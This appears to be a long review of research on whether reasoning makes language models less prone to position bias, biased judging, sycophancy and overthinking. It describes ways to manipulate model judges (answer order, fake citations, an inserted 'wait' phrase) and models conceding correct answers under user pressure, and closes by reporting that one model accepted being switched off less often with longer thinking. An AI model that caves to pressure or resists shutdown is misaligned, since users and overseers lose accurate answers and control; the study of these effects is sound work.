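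Position has the most influence when the model has little preference between the options. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open models the same pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a higher risk, and in 42% where the model valued the two portfolios about equally.

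When the model rates two products almost equally, the buyer may lose little if list order decides between them, but can lose more if those ratings are wrong. The seller at the top of the list gains a sale each time, and those sales add up when the same model is used to shop for millions of people.

Position bias also affects the multiple-choice questions that models write. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, recorded where models put the right answers. Gemini 3 Pro favoured B and C, and nearly all the models used D too rarely, so a student who knew this could guess better than chance. Reasoning models improved the most when the prompt asked for a balanced spread. Some of them can evidently correct a position bias when told about it and when the target is easy to count.

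### Questions with a right answer

The best evidence that thinking helps comes from questions with an answer key. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, took about 14,000 questions from MMLU and ran each one four times, with the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn. Their measure of bias is

gap = highest accuracy at any position − lowest accuracy at any position

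If a model scores 80% when the correct answer is at A, 74% when it is at D, and somewhere in between for the other positions, its gap is 6 points. The researchers first tested models in their ordinary mode, with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step".

| Model | Gap, direct answer | Gap, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
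| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Written reasoning helped most of the models with large gaps, but not GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2, whose gaps were already small. It was also less reliable in other languages. With the same instruction, the gap was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic.

Li and colleagues then turned on thinking mode in two models. DeepSeek-V3.2 became less biased, while DeepSeek-V4, which already had little bias, became less accurate. They conclude that thinking models are nearly immune to position bias, which is a broad claim to base on two models from one developer.

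Thinking also helped when the models had to find an answer in a set of 20 documents. Ordinary models usually did worse when the one useful document was in the middle, but the two DeepSeek models performed more evenly across positions with thinking on. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which thinking improved DeepSeek-V3.2's results. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of them and had missed the most relevant document in 28%. Thinking may therefore help by making the model compare the documents before it answers, but the analysis left out questions on which thinking made the results worse. The wider evidence is also thin, because long-document reasoning benchmarks rarely vary where the task appears (*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, 2026).

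In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the answer choices in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The eight models tested were all reasoning models.

| Model | Right only in original order | Right only after shuffling | Share of questions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 6 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 11 | 2.4% |
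| QwQ-32B | 32 | 32 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 130 | 129 | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 150 | 158 | 29.7% |

Ku infers that the small models were answering partly at random, because they gained about as many questions as they lost. But position bias could produce the same balance, because if a model favours A, a random shuffle moves about as many right answers into A as out of it. The better evidence against position bias is that no model chose any letter significantly too often. The small models were also very inconsistent when the order stayed the same. The 7B version gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of the questions.

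The large models were clearly steady on this test, but they were also right at least 93% of the time, which left little room for option order to matter. Ku also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 with thinking off and found them 2.5 to 3.4 points less accurate, but did not shuffle the options in that condition, so the experiment doesn't show whether thinking made the models steady.

### More bias in longer traces

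Xiao Wang (2026) found in *More Thinking, More Bias* that, within each model, position bias tended to be higher where the reasoning trace was longer. This was true in 12 of 13 model configurations after controlling for accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.41, which means trace length accounts for about 1% to 17% of the variation in bias.

DeepSeek-R1's overall bias score obscures how much more biased it was in its longest traces. The score was 0.019 overall but 0.071 in the longest quarter of traces. If the overall score is a simple average of the four quarters, the other three averaged less than 0.002.

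Controlling for accuracy matters because hard questions produce both longer traces and more wrong answers. But accuracy is only a rough measure of difficulty. A model may get two questions right equally often, yet find the options much harder to tell apart in one of them. It might think longer about that question and also be more easily swayed by the order of its options, even if the longer thinking doesn't cause the bias.

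Other studies show that such correlations reveal little about how longer thinking affects bias. In *Value Leakage* (2026), most models were less biased in longer traces, but the paper cautions against attributing this to length, because models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found correlations of only −0.15 to −0.23 between trace length and correct answers, and concluded that length alone predicts bias poorly.

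Resuming a trace from later and later points, as Xiao Wang also did, is a better way to study cause because the question stays the same. However, a later starting point gives the model more of its own earlier text, which may already lean towards one option, so the design can show whether the accumulated reasoning affects the answer but not whether its length matters apart from its content.

Buchanan and Foster changed the amount of reasoning directly by asking four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. They then estimated a position term, α. When a model values two portfolios equally, it chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−α), which gives the percentages below.

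| Model | α without reasoning | α with reasoning | Chance of choosing the first, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 54% → 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 59% → 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 67% → 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | −1.14 | 58% → 24% |

With reasoning, the order bias grew in three models and reversed in the fourth, Qwen3 8B. The reversal is less certain than it appears, because Qwen3 8B's estimate was already −0.97 without reasoning on a different sample of portfolios. Three of the four are ordinary models that were told to explain themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning training. But it shows that written reasoning can increase the effect of order when there is no right answer.

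### Why the findings can both be true

Suppose answer order decides a model's answer on 10 of 100 questions when it doesn't think. With thinking, the model solves 90 of the questions clearly enough that order has no effect, but order decides its answer on 4 of the other 10. The overall rate has fallen from 10% to 4%, but the rate among the 10 hardest questions is 40%. If those 10 questions also have the longest traces, bias will rise with trace length even though thinking reduced bias overall.

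If a model leans towards A on some hard questions and D on others, the two can cancel out in overall measures. Li and colleagues' gap compares average accuracy at each position, and Ku's letter test checks for an overall preference, so both can miss this pattern.

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) suggests how thinking could have opposite effects on different questions. It compared a model's predictions on matched versions of a case, which differed in a detail that should not affect the prediction. As the model thought, it became more confident in the answer it was already moving towards on each version. If it was moving towards the same answer on both, any difference between its predictions disappeared. If biased evidence entered the reasoning for one version, the model ended up confidently giving two different answers.

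The same thing may happen with answer order. When the options differ clearly, the model should choose the same one in either order, and thinking makes it more certain of that choice. But thinking could also turn a slight preference caused by the order into a confident choice when the options are nearly tied. This would also explain the results for the small models, since portfolio choices often have no decisive argument. It remains a hypothesis because none of these studies varied difficulty, order and the amount of thinking together.

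For anyone using such a model, results on the hardest questions may matter more than the average, because people tend to seek advice on close decisions and someone trying to exploit the model can look for them. A simple defence is to ask each question with the answers in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of queries but catches the near-ties that more thinking may not resolve.

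### Reasoning models as judges

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with Llama 3.3, the model DeepSeek built it from. They used four sets of paired answers with a known human preference and four sets of factual questions with ten options each. To these they added either a false claim that most people preferred the wrong answer or an authority that seemed to support the wrong answer.

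The figures below give the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the four sets of each type.

| Cue and type of question | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1, 70B version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False majority, preference | −7 | −33 | −21 | −37 | −28 |
| False majority, factual | −1 | −3 | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| False authority, preference | +5 | 0 | +3 | −1 | +3 |
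| False authority, factual | −7 | −22 | −11 | −14 | −20 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models were no more robust to the majority claim on preference questions. Their figures don't quite support that, since both reasoning models lost less accuracy than their non-reasoning counterparts. But the claim still had a large effect. On one preference set, it reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 73% to 37%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, was affected much less by the claim than either reasoning model.

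Small differences in the table mean little, since DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the same preference set with no cue added was 70% in one test and 54% in another. The protection against false authority is inconsistent, because DeepSeek-R1 did better than its counterpart while the 70B version did worse.

Position bias was much weaker in DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3. On the preference questions, accuracy was higher when the better answer came second, by an average of 35 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. In chemistry, DeepSeek-V3 scored 57% when the right answer was first of ten and 37% when it was last, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 92% and 91%. DeepSeek-V3 therefore favoured the second answer in a pair but earlier answers in a list of ten, so someone trying to exploit its bias after testing only pairs would choose the wrong position in a longer list.

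Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models favour later answers because conclusions come after the reasoning in their training texts. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek models favoured the later one more. Anyone who can add text to the material being judged could exploit this. But the phrase also worked on DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues think the DeepSeek models may share training data that causes the effect.

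Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, found a stronger preference for later conclusions when a model judged its own work. When an answer from partway through Qwen3-8B's reasoning differed from its final answer, they asked the model to choose between the two. They hid which was which and balanced the order. Qwen3-8B chose the final answer 97.7% of the time on a set of story-based reasoning problems and 95.1% of the time on a harder version of MMLU. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose correctly 0% and 6.7% of the time, respectively.

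Shen and Yao call this a preference for longer reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the model works through the problem again, makes the same mistake and picks the answer that matches. Either way, a model asked to review its own reasoning would have caught almost none of these errors.

Prompts warning against bias helped with some cues but hardly at all with answer order. Wang and colleagues told models to check themselves for bias in general. When DeepSeek-R1 was told that most people favored a wrong answer, this prompt raised its accuracy from 81% to 92% in chemistry and from 50% to 57% on one preference set. Five worked examples of resisting a majority raised accuracy on the preference set to 75% but had no effect in chemistry. In the tests of answer order, neither the general prompt nor one that warned about order changed average accuracy by more than four points.

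### Judges released in 2026

Answer order affects newer judges much less. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, along with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their main data came from an existing benchmark that always showed the better answer first, so a judge biased towards the first answer would look accurate. They randomised the order, and sent each original question twice to measure how often verdicts changed even when the question stayed the same. The 2026 models hardly ever changed their verdict when the answers swapped places.

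Fake citations still changed 32 of 100 verdicts by GPT-6.1 Sol, even though they add nothing to an answer. Someone seeking a better grade from this judge therefore has more reason to try fake citations than to manipulate answer order.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested Jev and seven similar models, known as typed decision models, which write no reasoning. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are based on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the language-model judges. Comparing them with Qwen can't show whether the short explanation that the language models write before each verdict helps, because the decision models also had extra training. The cues mostly changed verdicts that the decision models were already unsure about, as in Buchanan and Foster's near-ties.

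A well-written argument can also mislead a judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that grade answers to questions involving images. Plausible explanations made all of them except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna more likely to accept an answer. This influence is harder to remove than an order effect. A company can swap two answers and compare the verdicts, but it can't delete every explanation, because the judge often needs to assess the explanation itself.

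## Are reasoning models harder to talk out of a correct answer?

Reasoning models are usually harder to talk out of a correct answer, provided they can work out the answer for themselves. The same model gave up far fewer correct answers when researchers switched reasoning on, and in one experiment with logic puzzles and equations, two models never gave one up. Reasoning helps less when the first answer was close to a guess. On matters of opinion, some models agree with the user about as often after thinking as before.

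### Sycophancy and reasonable changes of mind

Suppose a shop's AI assistant correctly tells a customer that the refund period is 30 days, and the customer replies, "I'm sure it's 60." If the assistant agrees, the shop loses money, and any customer who learns of this can do the same. The assistant's error is called sycophancy, which means moving towards what the user appears to believe or want without good reason.

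A model sometimes has good reason to change its answer when a user disagrees, because disagreement is evidence. If a model is 90% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and a user who is right about such questions 60% of the time independently reaches the opposite answer, Bayes' rule lowers the model's odds of being right from 9:1 to 6:1, so it should still be about 86% sure. If it had been only 60% sure, its odds would fall from 1.5:1 to 1:1, and switching would be no worse than staying. If the user then repeats the claim, the model's confidence should stay the same, since repetition adds no evidence.

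*BASIL* (2025) bases its measures of sycophancy on this kind of calculation, allowing for the change that the evidence would justify. Most tests use a simpler method, in which a user disputes the model's correct first answer without offering any new fact or argument. But a correct first answer can be a lucky guess, and there is little reason to stick with a guess. A model that ignored users would also get a perfect score. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) warns that reducing sycophancy without deciding how much weight users' statements deserve makes models less responsive to context in general.

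### Asking models to reason first

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions with a right answer and as many without one. Some prompts suggested an option the model had not chosen when asked neutrally, presented as the view of either the user or a Stanford professor. On questions with a right answer, the suggestion was always wrong. Each model answered once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning.

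| Group | Followed the suggestion without reasoning | Followed it with reasoning | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Yes | Yes | 10,692 (22%) |
| Corrected | Yes | No | 8,467 (17%) |
| Induced | No | Yes | 3,176 (6%) |
| Consistently unbiased | No | No | 26,948 (55%) |

Reasoning reduced the overall rate of sycophantic answers from 39% to 28%, but for every eight sycophantic answers it corrected, it introduced about three new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for 42% of these new cases. When its original answer was correct, it switched to the user's wrong answer 8% of the time without reasoning and 17% of the time with it. For Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning lowered the same rate from 38% to 8%.

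OpenAI's o3-mini, the only reasoning model in the study, went from 5% to 1%. It reasons before answering regardless of the prompt, so this comparison measures the effect of adding an instruction to think step by step.

Some of the induced cases may not be sycophancy. The baseline was the model's neutral answer without reasoning, so a case could count as induced even if reasoning alone would have led the model to the suggested option.

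### Reasoning more and checking more

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, varied reasoning directly in newer models. They tested eight models with reasoning off, then retested two of them, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, at maximum reasoning. Each conversation began with a neutral question. The user then pushed a particular answer three times, more directly each time. Across 200 questions and 13 styles of pressure, the researchers counted how often the model's last reply endorsed the pushed answer, excluding conversations where the model had endorsed it from the start.

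The study's main idea is that some claims take more work to check than others. A logic puzzle might ask which pet the Dane owns, and the user might insist that it is the dog. One clue may be enough to rule that out, or the model may have to combine a dozen. For each puzzle, a program calculated the smallest number of clues needed to refute the user's answer. With reasoning off, the eight models adopted the user's answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts, 6.4% of those where one clue could refute it, and 48% of those where refuting it took 12 or 16 clues.

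Most of these concessions happened when the model did not know the answer. On the harder puzzles, models conceded in 11 of 310 conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve, which the researchers call flips, and in 114 of 321 about puzzles they could not, which they call deference. With maximum reasoning, models could reliably solve nearly all the puzzles in the second group.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 5, off → maximum | GPT-5.6 Luna, off → maximum |
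|---|---|---|
| Harder puzzles solved before any pressure | 70% → 100% | 24% → 98% |
| Pushed answer adopted on harder puzzles | 19.2% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% |
| User's personal choice endorsed | 44.2% → 25.2% | 91.0% → 89.6% |

The fall from 19.2% overstates the effect on Claude Sonnet 5 because its replies on 14 items, mostly the largest problems, exceeded the token limit and were left out. Among conversations completed in both settings, the fall was 7.8 percentage points. Still, at maximum reasoning, neither model adopted an answer it was pushed toward in any of the 1,196 conversations about puzzles and equations.

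Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues stress that reasoning more is not the same as checking, since a model could use a long trace to build a case for the user's answer. When models held firm, their replies often included a check, such as quoting the clue that contradicted the user or putting the proposed numbers back into an equation. The results are consistent with checking being what helps models hold firm, but the experiment could not isolate its effect because maximum reasoning allowed both longer text and more checking. If this explanation is right, someone trying to exploit a model would do better to dispute claims that are hard to check. For example, a supplier might dispute an invoice total that depends on a dozen contract terms rather than the delivery date.

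Other comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning also mostly favour reasoning. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged Qwen3-32B eight times in a row. Turning thinking on cut the share of answers that flipped from right to wrong from 30.1% to 12.0% on general-knowledge questions and from 37.1% to 17.5% on a harder set. In *MedPRESS* (2026), where patients press a model to endorse unsafe medical claims over five turns, reasoning helped GPT-OSS-20B hold out 1.8 turns longer on average. Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained less than half a turn, and Phi-4-Mini gave way 0.4 turns sooner with reasoning.

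### Answers the model was never sure of

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, found much weaker protection on a task where checking is hardly possible. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people do only slightly better than chance. The study imitates the feedback stages of a multi-step agent, although the models used no tools. There were four conditions:

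- a single question
- a neutral request to reconsider
- a user who asserted the opposite of whatever the model had said
- a request to list reasons on both sides before judging again

When the user contradicted them, three reasoning models went from a right answer to a wrong one in an average of 17.3% of trials, compared with 21.5% for three other models from the same developers. The difference was not statistically significant. The rate for OpenAI's o3 was 18%. Asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of verdicts.

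Those percentages count all trials, including ones where the model's first answer was wrong. Dividing each percentage by that model's accuracy on the single question gives a rough estimate of the share of correct answers it abandoned.

| Model | Right at first | Right to wrong, all trials | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.5% | 18.0% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 13.0% | 23% |
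| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.5% | 14.5% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59.0% | 24.0% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.0% | 19.5% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.5% | 27.5% | 53% |

On this measure, the reasoning models did clearly better in two of the three pairs, with OpenAI's the exception. The user always argued for the opposite verdict, so GPT-4.1 had as many chances to change its answer as any other model. This counts against Jittham's suggestion that GPT-4.1 had little room to drift because it already called 92.5% of reviews genuine.

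These rates warrant caution. On average, 19.4% of trials went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3 points. The models are also old, and on a task this hard, a model could reasonably change its answer when a user disagrees.

### Giving way in the trace and in the answer

When a user asserts a wrong answer, a model might reason its way to that answer, or reason correctly and still give the user's answer. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, scored both the reasoning trace and the final answer in five models that answer questions about images. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure, then had the user assert a wrong answer in one of five ways, either with the original question or as a follow-up.

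Gemini 3 Flash gave way least often when the assertion came with the question (17% on average), and Grok 4.2 did so least often when it came as a follow-up (11%). Mistral Small 4 gave way most often in both cases (60% and 54%). All five models reason before they answer, so the study can't show whether reasoning helped. In the study, longer reasoning was not consistently linked to giving way more or less often.

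A model's reasoning trace and its answer almost always changed together. To test whether the trace affected the answer, Islam and colleagues took cases where a model had abandoned its correct answer under every kind of pressure, replaced its trace with the correct one it had written earlier, and left the user's claim in place. This restored the correct answer in 79% of cases on mathematics questions but only 31% on pathology images.

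That gap may be partly because the models knew little pathology. They got between 53% and 66% of those yes-or-no questions right, and guessing would get about half. A model that knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 63%, and more than half of its correct answers would be luck. The high rates on pathology, up to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning, therefore probably include a lot of deference.

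In the text-only experiment with Qwen3-32B, by contrast, the trace still reached the correct answer in about half of the cases where the model first gave way. The disagreement may come partly from scoring. Li, Krishnan and Padman asked a judge model which option the trace ended on, while Islam's team asked whether the trace showed signs of giving in to the user. A trace that wavered and then recovered could be scored as correct by the first method and as giving in by the second. The models also differed, and the mismatch between trace and answer was much rarer in a Gemma model that wrote its reasoning as part of its reply. A later section discusses how far a trace reveals what changed the answer.

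### Matters of opinion

If skill at checkable tasks made models more independent in general, reasoning should also make them less likely to agree with a suggestion on questions without a right answer. Feng and colleagues published group counts that let us compare the two kinds of question. The figures show how often models followed the suggestion, without and with reasoning.

| Type of question | User's suggestion | Professor's suggestion |
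|---|---|---|
| Has a right answer | 15% → 10% | 33% → 18% |
| No right answer | 26% → 27% | 72% → 48% |

Reasoning made models defer less to the professor, both on questions with a right answer and on matters of opinion. On matters of opinion, it had no overall effect on how often models agreed with the user, largely because of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without that model, reasoning lowered the rate slightly, from 32% to 28%. The difference between the two kinds of question was sharpest for the reasoning model o3-mini. When told to reason, it followed the professor on 8% of questions with a right answer and 71% of those without one.

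The two columns of a questionnaire like this are easier to compare than the two rows, because many of the opinion questions had only two options, so any change of answer was a change to the suggested one. Agreeing with a professor on a question nobody can settle is also less clearly a mistake than accepting a professor's incorrect arithmetic.

The same difficulty affects the results on personal choices in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. With reasoning off, the eight models endorsed the user's choice in 77% of conversations. Some of that agreement is reasonable, because what the user wants is relevant to what the user should do. But maximum reasoning reduced endorsement in Claude Sonnet 5 and barely changed it in GPT-5.6 Luna, even though both had become almost perfect on the puzzles. Models that solve the same problems equally well can therefore differ greatly in how readily they agree with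 a user. On contested policy questions, where developers train models to stay neutral, endorsement with reasoning off ranged from 0.4% for Grok 4.3 to 51.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Before-and-after tests also give little sign that reasoning training makes models harder to talk out of a correct answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models before and after a final stage of this training. After it, OLMo 3 7B agreed with users' opinions 93.5% of the time, up from 81.8%, and abandoned correct answers 67.9% of the time, up from 63.8%. Tülu 3 8B hardly changed on either measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also tested OLMo 3 7B and found that its rate of abandoning correct answers stayed stable through the same stage.

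The two teams disagree about the stage before the model is rewarded for correct answers, when it is trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In that stage, the rate rose from 12% to 32% in Blank's study, but only from 60.5% to 63.8% in Yang's. Their tests differ a lot. Blank's user makes one short challenge, while Yang's escalates through four rebuttals, including ones with justifications and citations. Neither team found that rewarding correct answers made the model more independent. This would be expected if the training questions seldom included a user who pushed back. But the evidence comes from two small models and doesn't cover the much longer reasoning training behind models such as o3.

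### What kind of pressure works

The studies conflict most on claimed expertise. Feng and colleagues found it far more persuasive than the user's own view. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* that an appeal to expertise was the least effective of eight kinds of pressure, and that suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective for every model. Claimed authority also had inconsistent effects on the judge models in the previous section.

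The wording may explain much of this. In Feng's professor prompt, the professor endorses a particular option, while the expert in the other study only tells the model that it is wrong, so the model has to find an alternative itself. Feng's user prompt also adds "but I'm curious what you think", which invites the model to disagree, and the professor prompt doesn't. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* controlled for wording by adding different openings to an identical push. Fallacious openings, including appeals to authority, produced slightly less agreement than plain repetition (12.9% against 15.0%).

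Results also vary by model. In the study of eight kinds of pressure, eight of nine reasoning models were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o. The exception, Claude 4.5, had the highest accuracy before any pressure, at 95%, but gave way most, averaging 86% during the challenges, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. It was particularly susceptible to being told that most people disagreed.

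## When does thinking longer make answers worse?

Thinking longer is most likely to make answers worse when a question contains tempting but irrelevant information, or leaves out a fact the model needs. On ordinary problems, it usually helps or makes little difference. Results differ a lot between models, and in some studies it's unclear whether long thinking caused the wrong answers or the models thought longer because they were already stuck.

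### Two ways to vary the length

Gema and colleagues conducted the main study of this question. They looked for inverse scaling, where performance falls as test-time thinking increases, in nine reasoning models from 2025: three Claude models, three of OpenAI's o-series, and three open models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B).

The researchers used the two designs described in the first section. In the requested-length design, they prompted the model to use all of a set thinking budget. In the natural-length design, they compared shorter and longer answers to the same question.

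Lower accuracy when a model is asked to think longer is better evidence that thinking does harm than lower accuracy when it thinks longer on its own, since the model may have produced a long trace because it had already gone wrong. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes the hypothesis that long answers come from traces in which the model starts with a mistake and struggles to recover. A first guess can also prompt a model to keep thinking, as the next section discusses.

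### Counting two things

In the simplest task, the model counts two items. In one example from Gema and colleagues, you have an apple and an orange, and according to a friend's riddle, there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel. The model must say how many fruits you have. The answer to every question in this task is 2. The researchers wrote 2,500 questions with one to five mathematical distractors like the riddle, and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code instead.

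The table shows how accuracy changed with longer thinking when the distractors were mathematical.

| Model | Requested length | Natural length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% → about 85–90% | Similar fall |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 | Fell | Fell |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No clear trend | 70% → 30% with five distractors |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rose, then levelled off | Fell |
| o4-mini | Rose with several distractors | Fell slightly, staying above 92% |
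| o3 | Nearly perfect throughout | Fell slightly, staying above 92% |
| o3-mini | Nearly perfect throughout | Nearly perfect throughout |

Only the Claude models got worse in both versions. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest fall, but only at natural length, so its longest traces may have resulted from trouble it was already having with the question. The o3 model may have stayed steady partly because its traces were shorter.

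One of Claude Opus 4's traces shows how the error happens. The question mentioned a board game and a video game, a 13% chance that they were imported, a 61% chance that they came from a particular person, and a friend's opinion that the total was probably even and no more than 38. Without extended thinking, the model answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it considered 2 several times but kept returning to the percentages, then answered 26 because 13 × 2 is even and below 38. Gema and colleagues found that models often tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is sensible on exam questions because they seldom include irrelevant numbers.

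The Claude models still got worse with larger budgets when the researchers told them they could stop early, so the instruction to use the whole budget doesn't explain the decline.

Python snippets used as distractors affected the models differently. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to about 80% as the requested reasoning length increased, while o3 improved with more thinking, though its accuracy was lower overall. DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed. A distractor that works on one model may therefore fail on another, so anyone using one would need to know which model they were targeting.

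### Trivial questions that look like famous puzzles

OpenAI's o3 was good at ignoring distractors, but it had trouble with trivial questions that looked like well-known paradoxes. One question is based on the birthday paradox, in which a group of only 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday. It describes a room of people, gives a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are (one).

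When the researchers requested a particular reasoning length, o3 did better on these questions as they added more distractors. Gema and colleagues think this is because the extra text hid the resemblance to the famous puzzle. When o3 recognised the puzzle, it apparently tried to apply the complicated solution it had learned and overlooked the actual question. Other models often began their reasoning traces by naming the paradox, which supports this explanation. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also became less accurate on these questions as they thought for longer.

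A model may do well on the Linda test because it has seen the puzzle before, but here familiarity leads it to answer a different question from the one asked.

### Predicting grades from the wrong feature

The second task used real survey data on students. The model had to predict a student's grade, on a scale of 0 to 10, from their stress level and their daily hours of study, sleep, socialising and exercise. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades.

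Claude Opus 4's grade predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress as its thinking budget grew. One student, whose actual grade was 7.3, studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and reported 9 hours of physical activity.

| Thinking budget | Claude Opus 4's prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | 6.7 |
| 16,384 tokens | 5 |

The model's first impression that studying matters most was closer to the truth than the reasoning in its longer traces. There, it argued that so much exercise and so little sleep must hurt the student's grades, which sounds plausible but gives those features more weight than the data support.

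The decline was less consistent than in the counting task. At requested length, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini clearly got worse, Qwen3-32B improved, and most other models showed weak or mixed trends. At natural length, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse.

Giving the models 8 or 16 examples of other students with their real grades largely fixed the problem. Every model's predictions became more accurate, and only o3-mini still got worse with more thinking. In the traces, models look for the most similar student among the examples and start from that student's grade.

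This remedy depends on having representative examples. The researchers also built a dataset in which students who studied more got better grades overall but worse grades within each group. The models' typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 grade points when the examples came from the test student's own group, and 1.2 to 1.5 points when they came from a different group. Increasing the thinking from about 100 to 20,000 tokens did not reduce the larger error. Someone can therefore mislead the model by choosing unrepresentative examples.

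### Logic puzzles and the problem of getting stuck

The third task used 200 logic-grid puzzles. In one, eight people stand in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, favourite football team and so on. In one clue, the squash player is immediately to the left of the person who likes fishing, and in another, that person is immediately to the left of the Tennessee Titans supporter. The model must combine dozens of such clues to work out where the Titans supporter stands.

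All nine models were less accurate in their longer reasoning traces when they chose how long to think. In the version of the experiment that requested a specific length, the three Claude models and o3-mini generally improved with bigger budgets, though not always steadily, and the other five showed no clear trend.

Gema and colleagues suggest that models overthink more when they choose the length themselves. They found that the shortest traces worked through the clues systematically, while the longest tried many arrangements and doubted correct deductions. But a model that makes an early mistake will run into contradictions and try more arrangements, which lengthens its trace. Since bigger budgets didn't generally reduce accuracy, the result from self-chosen lengths is weak evidence that longer thinking itself lowered accuracy.

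### How far the result reaches

Gema and colleagues built their tasks to find failures, so we can't infer from their results how often longer thinking makes answers worse in ordinary use. They also looked for inverse scaling on existing tests, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and found little of it.

- On four sets of school arithmetic problems, accuracy hardly changed with more thinking. One set included irrelevant numbers, but the models' traces were all under 1,000 tokens, much shorter than in the counting task.
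- On nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, more thinking mostly helped or made no difference. One exception was a test of resisting memorised phrases, on which Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended thinking than without it.
- In the counting task, distractors about AI, psychology or philosophy reduced accuracy by at most about two percentage points. One of them falsely suggested that 90% of models agreed with a user that there were four items.

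Distractors seem to do the most harm when they look like part of the calculation. In a separate test of attitudes, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% with longer thinking, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%.

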